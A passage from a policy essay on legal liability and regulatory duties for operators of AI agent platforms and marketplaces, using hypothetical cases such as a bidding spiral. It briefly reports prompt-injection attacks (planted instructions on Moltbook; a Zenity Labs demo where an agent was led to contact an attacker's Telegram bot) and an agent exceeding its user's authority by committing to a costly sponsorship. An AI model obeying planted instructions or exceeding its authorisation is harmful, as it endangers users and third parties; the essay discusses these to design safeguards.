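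The way Chen and colleagues assign blame creates another problem. If a checking agent misses an error it was supposed to catch, they blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until then. This is sensible for repairing software, but in court it could favour a platform operator that had no check over one whose check failed. Comparing the outcome with and without a pause avoids this problem because it tests the rule without assuming that any agent was at fault.

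### What the records need to show

A claimant can't run any of these tests without records, and an outsider such as the forecaster starts with none. Adoni quotes Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer, who thinks the decisive question in a lawsuit over agent trading may at first be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. In her view, the evidence should include the user's original instructions, the data the agent received and any warnings or blocks from the broker.

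In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argues that current liability law assumes one agent working for one principal. For example, the rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. But an agent may choose other companies' agents while it works, possibly without anyone having approved the combination.

She proposes that regulators require a record each time one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She also proposes a common identity standard that links every agent to a developer. She wants legislators to decide how to divide liability among developers whose agents combined without a person's approval. They could make each developer liable for the full loss, divide the loss in proportion to fault, or presume that the developer of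 the agent in charge is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

The first two proposals would help a claimant whose loss passed through a chain of subcontracted work. They would help the forecaster less, because the bidding agents didn't hand work to each other. The forecaster needs the sequence of bids, what each agent could see at the time and the exact version of the bidding rule. The suggested presumption doesn't fit its case either, since no agent was in charge. On a marketplace, it would make more sense to presume that the platform operator is responsible for harm that its rules could have prevented.

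*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) also treats the log of an agent's interactions as the main evidence, but uses it to find where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A court could compare his request with what the agent agreed to. The forecaster's logs would show no such departure, only three agents doing what their owners had authorised.

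Yao also draws on the rule that people who act under a common plan can share liability. This rule suits agents that carry out a joint scheme, but the three bidders were competing for the same machines, and their owners had no common plan.

### Dividing the loss

Suppose the court accepts that the missing pause caused $60,000 of the forecaster's loss. The operator might reply that the forecaster should have noticed the price and stopped some of its machines. If a sensible company could have saved $10,000 this way, the court would subtract that amount, leaving $50,000.

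The operator would also try to make others pay part of the damages. The film studio and the drug company gave their agents sensible limits, so they probably weren't negligent. The reseller may have been careless to tell its agent to chase rising prices, even though the agent followed the instruction correctly. If a jury assigned 80% of the fault to the operator and 20% to the reseller, the operator's share would be $40,000 and the reseller's $10,000.

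California lets a claimant collect all its financial losses from any one party at fault. So the forecaster could collect $50,000 from the operator, which would then have to pursue the reseller for $10,000. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the forecaster would lose $10,000 if the reseller had no money.

The companies that trained the models would probably pay nothing, because their models worked as intended. Product liability is unlikely to help, since it generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. Lior told Axios that leading AI labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may also deserve a share. In the forecaster's case, the operator deserves the largest share because only it could have imposed the pause on all three agents.

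### Blaming the AI

A California law called AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, it bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The reseller therefore couldn't avoid liability by pointing out that it never approved the individual bids.

Anita Srinivasan criticises AB 316 for not specifying which company loses the autonomy defence when agents from several companies interact. The wording seems to answer this, since it covers every company that developed, modified or used the AI. But she is right that removing the defence for all of them doesn't settle how much each should pay. Yao similarly reads AB 316 as rejecting autonomy only as a standalone defence. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they didn't cause it or that someone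 else was more at fault.

AB 316 might not apply to a platform operator. If the marketplace runs its auctions with ordinary software, the operator may not have developed, modified or used any AI. But this would help the operator little, because the forecaster blames the operator's bidding rule, not its use of AI. The operator would do better to argue that the agents' owners caused the loss, which AB 316 doesn't prevent.

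*Mobley v. Workday* is the more useful case for a claim against a company that supplies a decision-making service. Workday provides employers with software that screens job applicants. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim against Workday proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning it acted on their behalf. Mukherjee and Chang quote the judge's warning that an artificial distinction between human and software decision-makers could "gut" modern discrimination law.

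The hiring marketplace from the earlier section could face a discrimination claim like the one against Workday if it rejected applicants for employers. The Workday ruling would not help the weather forecaster, because it relied on discrimination statutes that define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and negligence law has no such definition. The ruling also only allowed the claim to proceed and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

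### What Washington wants

The White House prefers lawsuits under existing law to new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm.

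This policy relies on lawsuits, but current law may not give some victims the right to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that there might be nobody to hold liable. The main US hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The forecaster has a different problem, because nobody did anything resembling a crime and the usual rule on financial losses may defeat its negligence claim.

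Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took a similar position at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. He said that this was not the time for new laws and that companies shouldn't escape liability by describing their agents as if they were people. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" and concludes that companies will in practice need detailed logs of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

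That may be too much to infer from remarks at an event, which aren't binding. But a company under investigation would be better off with such logs, and the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

If agents are tools, as Ferguson suggests, their users are the obvious parties to blame. That makes sense when a company's agent cheats its customers, but it fits the forecaster's case badly because the three owners used their agents properly. The FTC could pursue a platform operator that advertised safeguards it didn't have, but private parties such as the forecaster can't sue under the FTC Act.

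Several members of Congress want to go further. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to Senator Hawley's office (2025), in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, the act would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could bring product liability claims. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have a newer bill on hacking. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that it would make both the developers and the operators of agents civilly and criminally liable. "Operators" here seems to mean those who run the agents, not those who run the platform where the agents meet.

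*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill would probably help the forecaster only if it also covered purely financial losses and harm from models that worked properly. The bill might also make the model developer pay for harm caused by a rule it couldn't change.

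Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants need to show that a product was defective and caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It would not help the forecaster, because only individuals can claim and a purely financial loss is not enough.

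Suppose instead that agents belonging to three owners tidy up a consumer marketplace's storage service. Each agent deletes files on the reasonable assumption that another has copied them, and a family loses its photographs. The family could claim for the lost data. The directive treats software as a product even when it runs in the cloud, so a platform operator that developed the storage software is probably its manufacturer. A court might still have to decide where the software ends and a mere online service begins.

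When deciding whether the software was defective, the court must consider how it might be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. The family could therefore argue that software meant for several agents should stop them from deleting each other's last copies. This test suits harm from interactions between agents well because it doesn't depend on finding a fault in any of them.

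The directive also lets a court order the operator to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible. The family can benefit from several presumptions too, though the operator may try to rebut them.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The operator doesn't disclose the evidence | The product was defective |
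| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The likely defect, causal link or both |

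The presumptions in the first and last rows would help most in cases against agent platforms. If an operator refuses to hand over its logs, it risks losing the argument about the defect. If it discloses millions of confusing messages, it may still face a presumption if the family can show that a defect was likely. The presumption in the second row may help less, because an operator whose rules contain no AI may have no duties under the AI Act.

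A separate rule covers marketplaces that sell other companies' products to consumers. The platform operator can be liable for a defective agent if an average consumer would think the agent came from the operator or a trader it controls. Even then, the operator can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. This rule gives operators a good reason to know who built the agents they sell. It doesn't make them liable for interaction rules, so the family would be better off suing the operator as the manufacturer of its own software.

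If several companies are liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full amount from any of them. Contract terms cannot exclude or limit this liability.

### When the terms blame the customer

Many platform operators will try to put responsibility on their customers, as Robinhood did when it told the journalist Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for their agents. That statement is not a contract, but a company could easily write the same thing into its terms of service.

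Such a term could work well against a customer who simply loses money. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that an agent's trades would very probably count as valid under brokers' current terms. But California doesn't enforce terms that excuse a company's own fraud or deliberate harm, and its courts generally refuse to enforce advance releases for gross negligence.

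A platform's terms can't take away a bystander's right to sue, because the bystander never accepted them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz likewise notes that contracts between businesses and AI vendors don't bind consumers or regulators. It adds that courts may closely examine a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the AI.

The operator's own safeguards may also contradict its disclaimer. Besides the limits described earlier, Robinhood has a support team that can review what a customer asked for and what the agent did. These features are sensible, but they also show that the company has some control and useful records. Aristidou expects responsibility for agent trading to fall increasingly on those who have control and can prevent harm, whatever software a company uses.

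Terms of service can still determine who ultimately bears the loss. In the computing marketplace, they might require the three agents' owners to reimburse the operator for any claim by an outsider. The forecaster would collect its $50,000 from the operator, which would then bill the owners. The film studio and the drug company could probably pay, although neither did anything wrong. If the operator could recover everything from them, it would have little financial reason to add the pause.

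## Duties that could be placed on platform operators

When lawsuits give platform operators too little reason to adopt safer rules, lawmakers could require precautions in advance. Six duties would address most of the harms described so far: checking who owns each agent, keeping records, testing rules before release, limiting and stopping activity, reporting incidents, and naming a person responsible for safety. Most existing guidance covers companies that build or use agents but leaves out platform operators.

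### Whom existing proposals address

The closest proposal concerns marketplaces for extensions, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, such as reading files or sending messages. In early February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported hundreds of malicious extensions in one public marketplace. Some add-ons on OpenClaw's marketplace looked like useful tools but delivered software that steals passwords. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, argues that a marketplace isn't ready to distribute extensions at scale unless its own records can answer four questions:

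- What ran?
- What access did it have at the time?
- What did it change?
- When did it stop?

Bouzoukas derives six minimum duties from this. A marketplace should verify publishers and track versions, describe each extension's access in plain language, restrict risky actions by default and give users a readable history. It should also be able to stop an extension quickly, and remove abusive ones within a stated time while notifying affected users.

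These duties would work well against a malicious or careless extension, but they would miss much of the harm that arises from interactions between agents. The computing marketplace in the weather forecaster's case could have answered all four questions about the three bidding agents, and the price would still have risen tenfold. Adding a fifth question about which interaction rules were in force would help. Extensions also often run on the user's own computer, so a marketplace can learn what an extension changed only if the agent's software reports back, which would give the user somewhat less privacy.

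Reid and colleagues cover more kinds of platform, sorting deployments into three tiers: singular governance, where one organisation governs every agent; federated governance, where several organisations accept common rules; and open environments, which have no central authority. Under federated governance, they distinguish the controls each organisation can apply to its own agents from those that only the shared framework can apply. A company that tells its agents to use less of a shared resource leaves more for its competitors' agents, so restraint works only if the framework enforces it on everyone. Reid and colleagues present these controls as options but make no policy recommendations.

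Chan and colleagues write mainly for researchers and developers who might build shared tools for agents, such as ways to identify agents or undo their actions. They point out that an agent ID is useful only if others recognise it. A single platform has less of this problem because its operator can require every agent to have an ID.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends limiting risks before deployment, keeping people accountable, using technical controls and helping users act responsibly. An insurer could apply it to agents that process claims, but it is less useful to a marketplace that hosts other companies' agents.

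The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the four UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. Its joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and is aimed largely at companies that offer them to consumers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which also covers technology providers and social media platforms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that some products may need authorisation at launch and others may come to need it as they develop. A platform operator would need authorisation if its product carried out a regulated activity, such as arranging loans, but not merely for writing rules for agents.

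US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would place duties on platform operators, but mostly to keep their platforms open to outside agents. His *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes the June draft, under which a large platform would have to file its security standards for agents with the FTC for the FTC to publish. The platform would also have to report suspected violations. If it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to publish its reasons and give the agent's provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC. Perplexity could have used such an appeal in its dispute with Amazon.

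### Admission checks and agent identity

A marketplace operator would verify each agent's owner, link that identity to the agent and recognise the agent if it came back after a ban. Other participants don't need to see the owner's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when necessary, for example when a victim sues.

Identity checks make it harder for an anonymous builder to cheat customers and disappear, or for one person to swing a vote or fill a queue by running hundreds of accounts (a Sybil attack). Reputation scores also depend on these checks, because without them an agent with a bad record could start again under a new name.

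Most of the evidence comes from observing open networks rather than comparing rules. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents, including 60 duplicate posts from one actor. A posting limit for each verified owner would probably have stopped most of the duplicates, but it would not have stopped someone who needed only one well-written post.

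Checks take staff time, and they drive away some hobbyists and people with good reasons to stay anonymous. They can also be slow. Warner's draft gives the FTC 180 days to evaluate an agent, and its builder may have moved it to a newer model by then. Checks also would not have prevented the bidding spiral, which could have happened even if the operator had known who owned all three agents.

### Records of exchanges between agents

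The operator would record who sent what to whom, when, with which permissions and under which version of the interaction rules. Reid and colleagues also describe taint tracing, which tags each piece of data with its origin so that investigators can follow a malicious instruction back to its source.

Keeping records lets victims prove claims and lets operators find the rule that failed, but it rarely prevents harm by itself. The best evidence for this duty is the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which full records made the faulty step much easier to identify, though it was still identified in only a minority of cases.

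Storing a log of agents' messages is cheap. If a marketplace handled a million exchanges a day at ten kilobytes each (invented figures), a year of records would take up about 3.7 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Confidentiality is a bigger concern. A drug company's bids may reveal what it is working on, and a store of everyone's messages would attract thieves. The operator should therefore leave passwords and API keys out of the log, encrypt the messages and limit access to investigators and courts. Six months, the period for which the AI Act makes deployers keep their logs, would be a sensible minimum, with a longer period for records of any reported incident.

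### Testing rules before release

Operators could be required to test a rule change before adopting it, first in a simulation with agents that run on several different models, then on a small random share of real activity. The case for this duty is relatively strong because, in the experiments described earlier, sensible precautions often failed and a rule could help on one platform but do harm on another.

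Reid and colleagues suggest that a platform's terms could require participants to join shared exercises. In some of these, testers would compromise one agent and see whether its instructions spread to the others. Testing agents one at a time isn't enough because it can't reliably predict this spread.

Testing every change before release is probably the most expensive of the six duties. A single run of the benchmark by Paliskara and colleagues uses billions of tokens, and an operator would need repeated runs on several models. Testing first would also delay urgent repairs. A better duty would cover only changes to who can join, how money moves, how agents are ranked and when activity stops, and it would let the operator release an emergency fix before testing it. The operator could keep the results for inspection instead of waiting for the kind of approval that a US stock exchange often needs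 to change a rule.

### Limits and halts

Operators could be required to set limits such as quotas, spending caps and delays before a transaction takes effect. Suppose thousands of consumers' agents switch to whichever energy company is cheapest. The company raises its price in response, so all the agents move to the next one, which raises its price too. Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays to slow such cycles. Random delays might work better than equal ones, because they would stop the agents from switching at the same time.

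When limits aren't enough, the operator would first slow agents down and then, if necessary, pause the whole platform. Reid and colleagues would hide the exact triggers for limits on shared resources so that agents can't game them. Stock exchanges publish their price bands, and a marketplace should probably do the same, because honest traders need to know when their orders might fail. Secrecy makes more sense for triggers that detect abuse.

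In one experiment, a software check blocked early checkouts, and trading pauses appear to have helped stock markets. Both suggest that limits work best when software enforces them. But every limit blocks some honest activity, and an operator could misuse a halt against a competitor's agents, so operators should have to record their reasons for each halt.

A halt can also leave a job half done, for example when an agent has paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel. The operator needs to decide in advance which actions to finish and which to reverse. Chan and colleagues use the term "rollbacks" for tools that reverse an agent's actions. Rollbacks are easier to provide while the marketplace still holds the money in escrow.

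An automatic pause is too harsh a response to suspected collusion. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% after stations in markets with two or three competitors adopted pricing software. The programs had no explicit way to communicate. An operator could monitor sellers' agents for matching price rises, but honest sellers also match prices when their costs go up, so a person should review the evidence before suspending anyone.

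### Incident reports

After a serious incident, the operator would have to tell a public authority what had happened, which rules were in force and what it had changed. This would mainly protect people on other platforms, whose operators could fix the same weakness before it caused harm. One report from the operator would also be more useful than the partial reports that the providers of several agents might file under the AI Act.

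Real data on agents' failures is scarce. Reid and colleagues note that public databases capture mostly dramatic failures that have already become known, while companies keep quieter ones private to protect their reputations. Warner has proposed a voluntary reporting system in a separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Companies might still keep those quieter failures private under such a system.

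Incident reporting would probably work better as a mix of compulsory and voluntary reports. Reports could be compulsory when losses spread across several owners, when someone gains control of other people's agents or when the operator has to halt the whole platform. Reports of near misses could be voluntary and confidential. US pilots have long been able to report safety problems this way to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Writing the reports takes little time compared with testing. The main danger is that an authority publishes a weakness before other platforms have fixed it.

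### A named person responsible for safety

The operator would register one senior person who has the authority to delay a new rule and halt the platform. Otherwise, engineers, lawyers and managers might each assume that somebody else is watching how the agents interact.

The experiment in which a safety lead made teams of agents safer studied software, so it is weak evidence about employees. British banking is a closer precedent, because its regulators can hold named senior managers personally responsible. In 2023, one regulator fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready for a computer migration that left many customers unable to use their accounts.

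The law could require a platform operator to name a person responsible for safety. This costs almost nothing if the operator already has a suitable manager. The duty fails if the operator picks a junior employee to take the blame, so the law should also require that the named person can overrule whoever is in charge of growth.

### What self-driving vehicles suggest

British law already distinguishes the company responsible for an automated vehicle from the company responsible for running it. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has one chapter on authorising vehicles and another on licensing operators. According to Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act*, the government had not fully implemented the Act in September 2026, so there is little experience of how well it works.

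| | Authorised self-driving entity | Licensed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who it usually is | The manufacturer or developer | Often the manufacturer, but it can be another company |
| What it answers for | How the vehicle drives | Detecting and responding to problems during a journey |
| When the law requires one | For every authorised vehicle | For journeys where nobody in the vehicle has to be in control |

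The government must design the licensing rules so that operators are reputable, financially sound and competent. It can attach conditions to a licence, suspend or withdraw it, and provide for appeals.

The Act assigns duties by function, and one company can perform both functions. In *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, Taylor Wessing expects that the licensed operator will typically be the manufacturer, which would then have both sets of duties. The same approach could apply to Anthropic's research feature, with Anthropic having one set of duties for the model and another for the rules the feature's subagents follow.

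The operator's main duty is realistic because it must notice problems and respond to them, without having to prevent every one. A marketplace operator, for example, can't predict everything its agents will do, but it can watch prices and pause trading. Requiring operators to be financially sound would help with small ones that can't pay damages, although a deposit or insurance might achieve the same thing without a licence.

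The comparison with licensed vehicle operators fits a company workflow better than a marketplace. A licensed operator oversees specific vehicles and journeys, much as an insurer oversees its own AI agents. A marketplace operator is more like the authority that sets the traffic lights, because it affects vehicles that belong to other people. The Act supports giving separate duties to separate functions, but it isn't a template for a marketplace operator's duties.

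Its provisions on redress might help victims whom negligence law leaves out. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the government can issue a notice to a company if it breaks the rules and road users suffer loss, damage or even "inconvenience" or "annoyance". If lawmakers let an authority issue similar notices to platform operators and order compensation, the weather forecaster might recover its money without having to overcome the usual rule on financial losses.

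### Fitting the duties to the platform

An operator should have a duty only where it controls the rule in question. The table applies this to the three running examples.

| Duty | Insurer's claims workflow | Marketplace such as OKX | Open network such as Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and identity | A list of agents and their permissions | A verified owner for every agent | A verified contact for heavy users; pseudonyms for the rest |
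| Records | Every step of each claim | Offers, payments, disputes and rule versions | Posts, edits and logins |
| Testing | New rules tried on past claims | A simulated market, then a small share of trades | Security tests before each release |
| Limits and halts | Quotas and approval of large payments | Spending caps, price pauses and escrow | Posting limits and a way to freeze the site |
| Incident reports | When customers or outsiders suffer harm | When losses spread across several owners | When keys leak or malicious instructions spread |
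| Named person | An existing senior manager | A senior employee who can halt trading | Whoever controls the servers |

The insurer doesn't need a new identity system because it chose every agent itself. The most important duty for Moltbook is the security test, because its database was exposed. Verifying every account there would be expensive and exclude many people for little benefit.

An operator can't control what agents do outside its platform. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which planted instructions made an agent open a new connection to an attacker's bot on Telegram, a messaging app. A marketplace can block such connections only for agents that run on its own servers, so it shouldn't have to record or police what agents do when they run elsewhere.

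### Which operators are big enough?

Senator Warner's draft bill covers platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. That threshold makes sense for a bill about access to dominant websites, but a safety law that used it would exempt nearly every agent platform, including one where a few hundred companies' agents move billions of dollars.

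The amount of money that agents move is a better measure, but it misses some dangerous platforms. A free directory of extensions may handle no payments and still distribute some that can read 100,000 people's email. A threshold for the more expensive duties should therefore count both the money agents can spend through a platform and the number of accounts they can use.

Every operator that admits other people's agents can afford some duties: keeping basic records, capping spending where agents can pay, maintaining a working halt mechanism and naming a contact. Bouzoukas likewise thinks that smaller marketplaces could manage the duties on the extension list, and warns against turning them into a proprietary badge that shuts out competitors. Small operators do seem able to manage records and halts, but they might be able to afford simulated tests on several models only if an independent body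 ran a shared test environment.

A person who runs agents at home for private use should have none of these duties. Lawmakers would also need to count platforms under common ownership together, or a company could split its marketplace into pieces that each fall below the threshold.

### Who would enforce the duties?

In the United States, Bouzoukas would have the FTC and state attorneys general enforce these duties under consumer protection law. Warner's draft also relies on the FTC and would count each affected user as a separate violation, so penalties could grow quickly with the size of a platform. Consumer law is a good basis for duties towards shoppers but a weaker one for a marketplace where companies trade computing time.

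Britain would start with several regulators. They have taken joint positions, including in a letter to ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026), but their cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies come forward. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint in the letter that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". An operator whose marketplace handles payments, personal data and advertising might not know which regulator to call during an emergency.

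One lead authority could receive registrations and incident reports and pass them on, while financial or health regulators set limits for their own sectors. The authority would need engineers who can read an operator's logs. Bouzoukas suggests that marketplaces publish the share of extensions with verified publishers and clear access disclosures, and the typical time it takes to disable an extension. An operator could raise the share by verifying publishers carelessly, so inspectors should check a random sample against the records.

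Foreign and anonymous operators are harder to reach, but governments can influence them through their customers. Bouzoukas proposes that public contracts require any marketplace involved to produce the necessary records, and that regulators in sensitive sectors ask for the same evidence before they allow agents into finance or healthcare. This would put pressure on a platform that wants business customers but would have little effect on one that depends on hobbyists.

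### Should compliance limit liability?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. It would give platform operators a strong reason to comply and make their costs more predictable. But a safe harbour that gave complete protection from liability would be a mistake at this stage. Plausible precautions can fail, so an operator could follow every item on an official list and still have an unsafe platform, with no reason to look for better precautions.

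If compliance had no effect on liability, operators would still face fines for breaking the rules, but a jury might see little difference between a careful company and a careless one. A sensible compromise would be for courts to presume that an operator that fulfilled a duty took reasonable care over the harm that duty addresses, while allowing the victim to try to prove otherwise.

If the computing marketplace had tested a five-minute pause and introduced it before the price spike, the forecaster would have to show, for example, that the operator knew from earlier spikes that the pause was too short. The presumption wouldn't extend to other harms, so identity checks would not excuse a missing spending cap.

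The presumption could also work in the other direction. If the operator failed to keep the required records, the court could presume that the records would have supported the forecaster's account. The EU's Product Liability Directive already has a similar rule.

If lawyers can use an incident report as an admission of fault, operators will write as little as possible. The law could keep voluntary reports out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to the victim. The victim would then be no worse off than if nobody had written a report.

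Lawmakers would also have to decide whether an operator's contracts may make customers pay for harm caused by the operator's own breach of duty. A ban on such terms would stop the marketplace from billing the film studio and the drug company for losses that resulted from its failure to introduce the pause. The operator could still recover money from the owner of an agent that had broken the rules.
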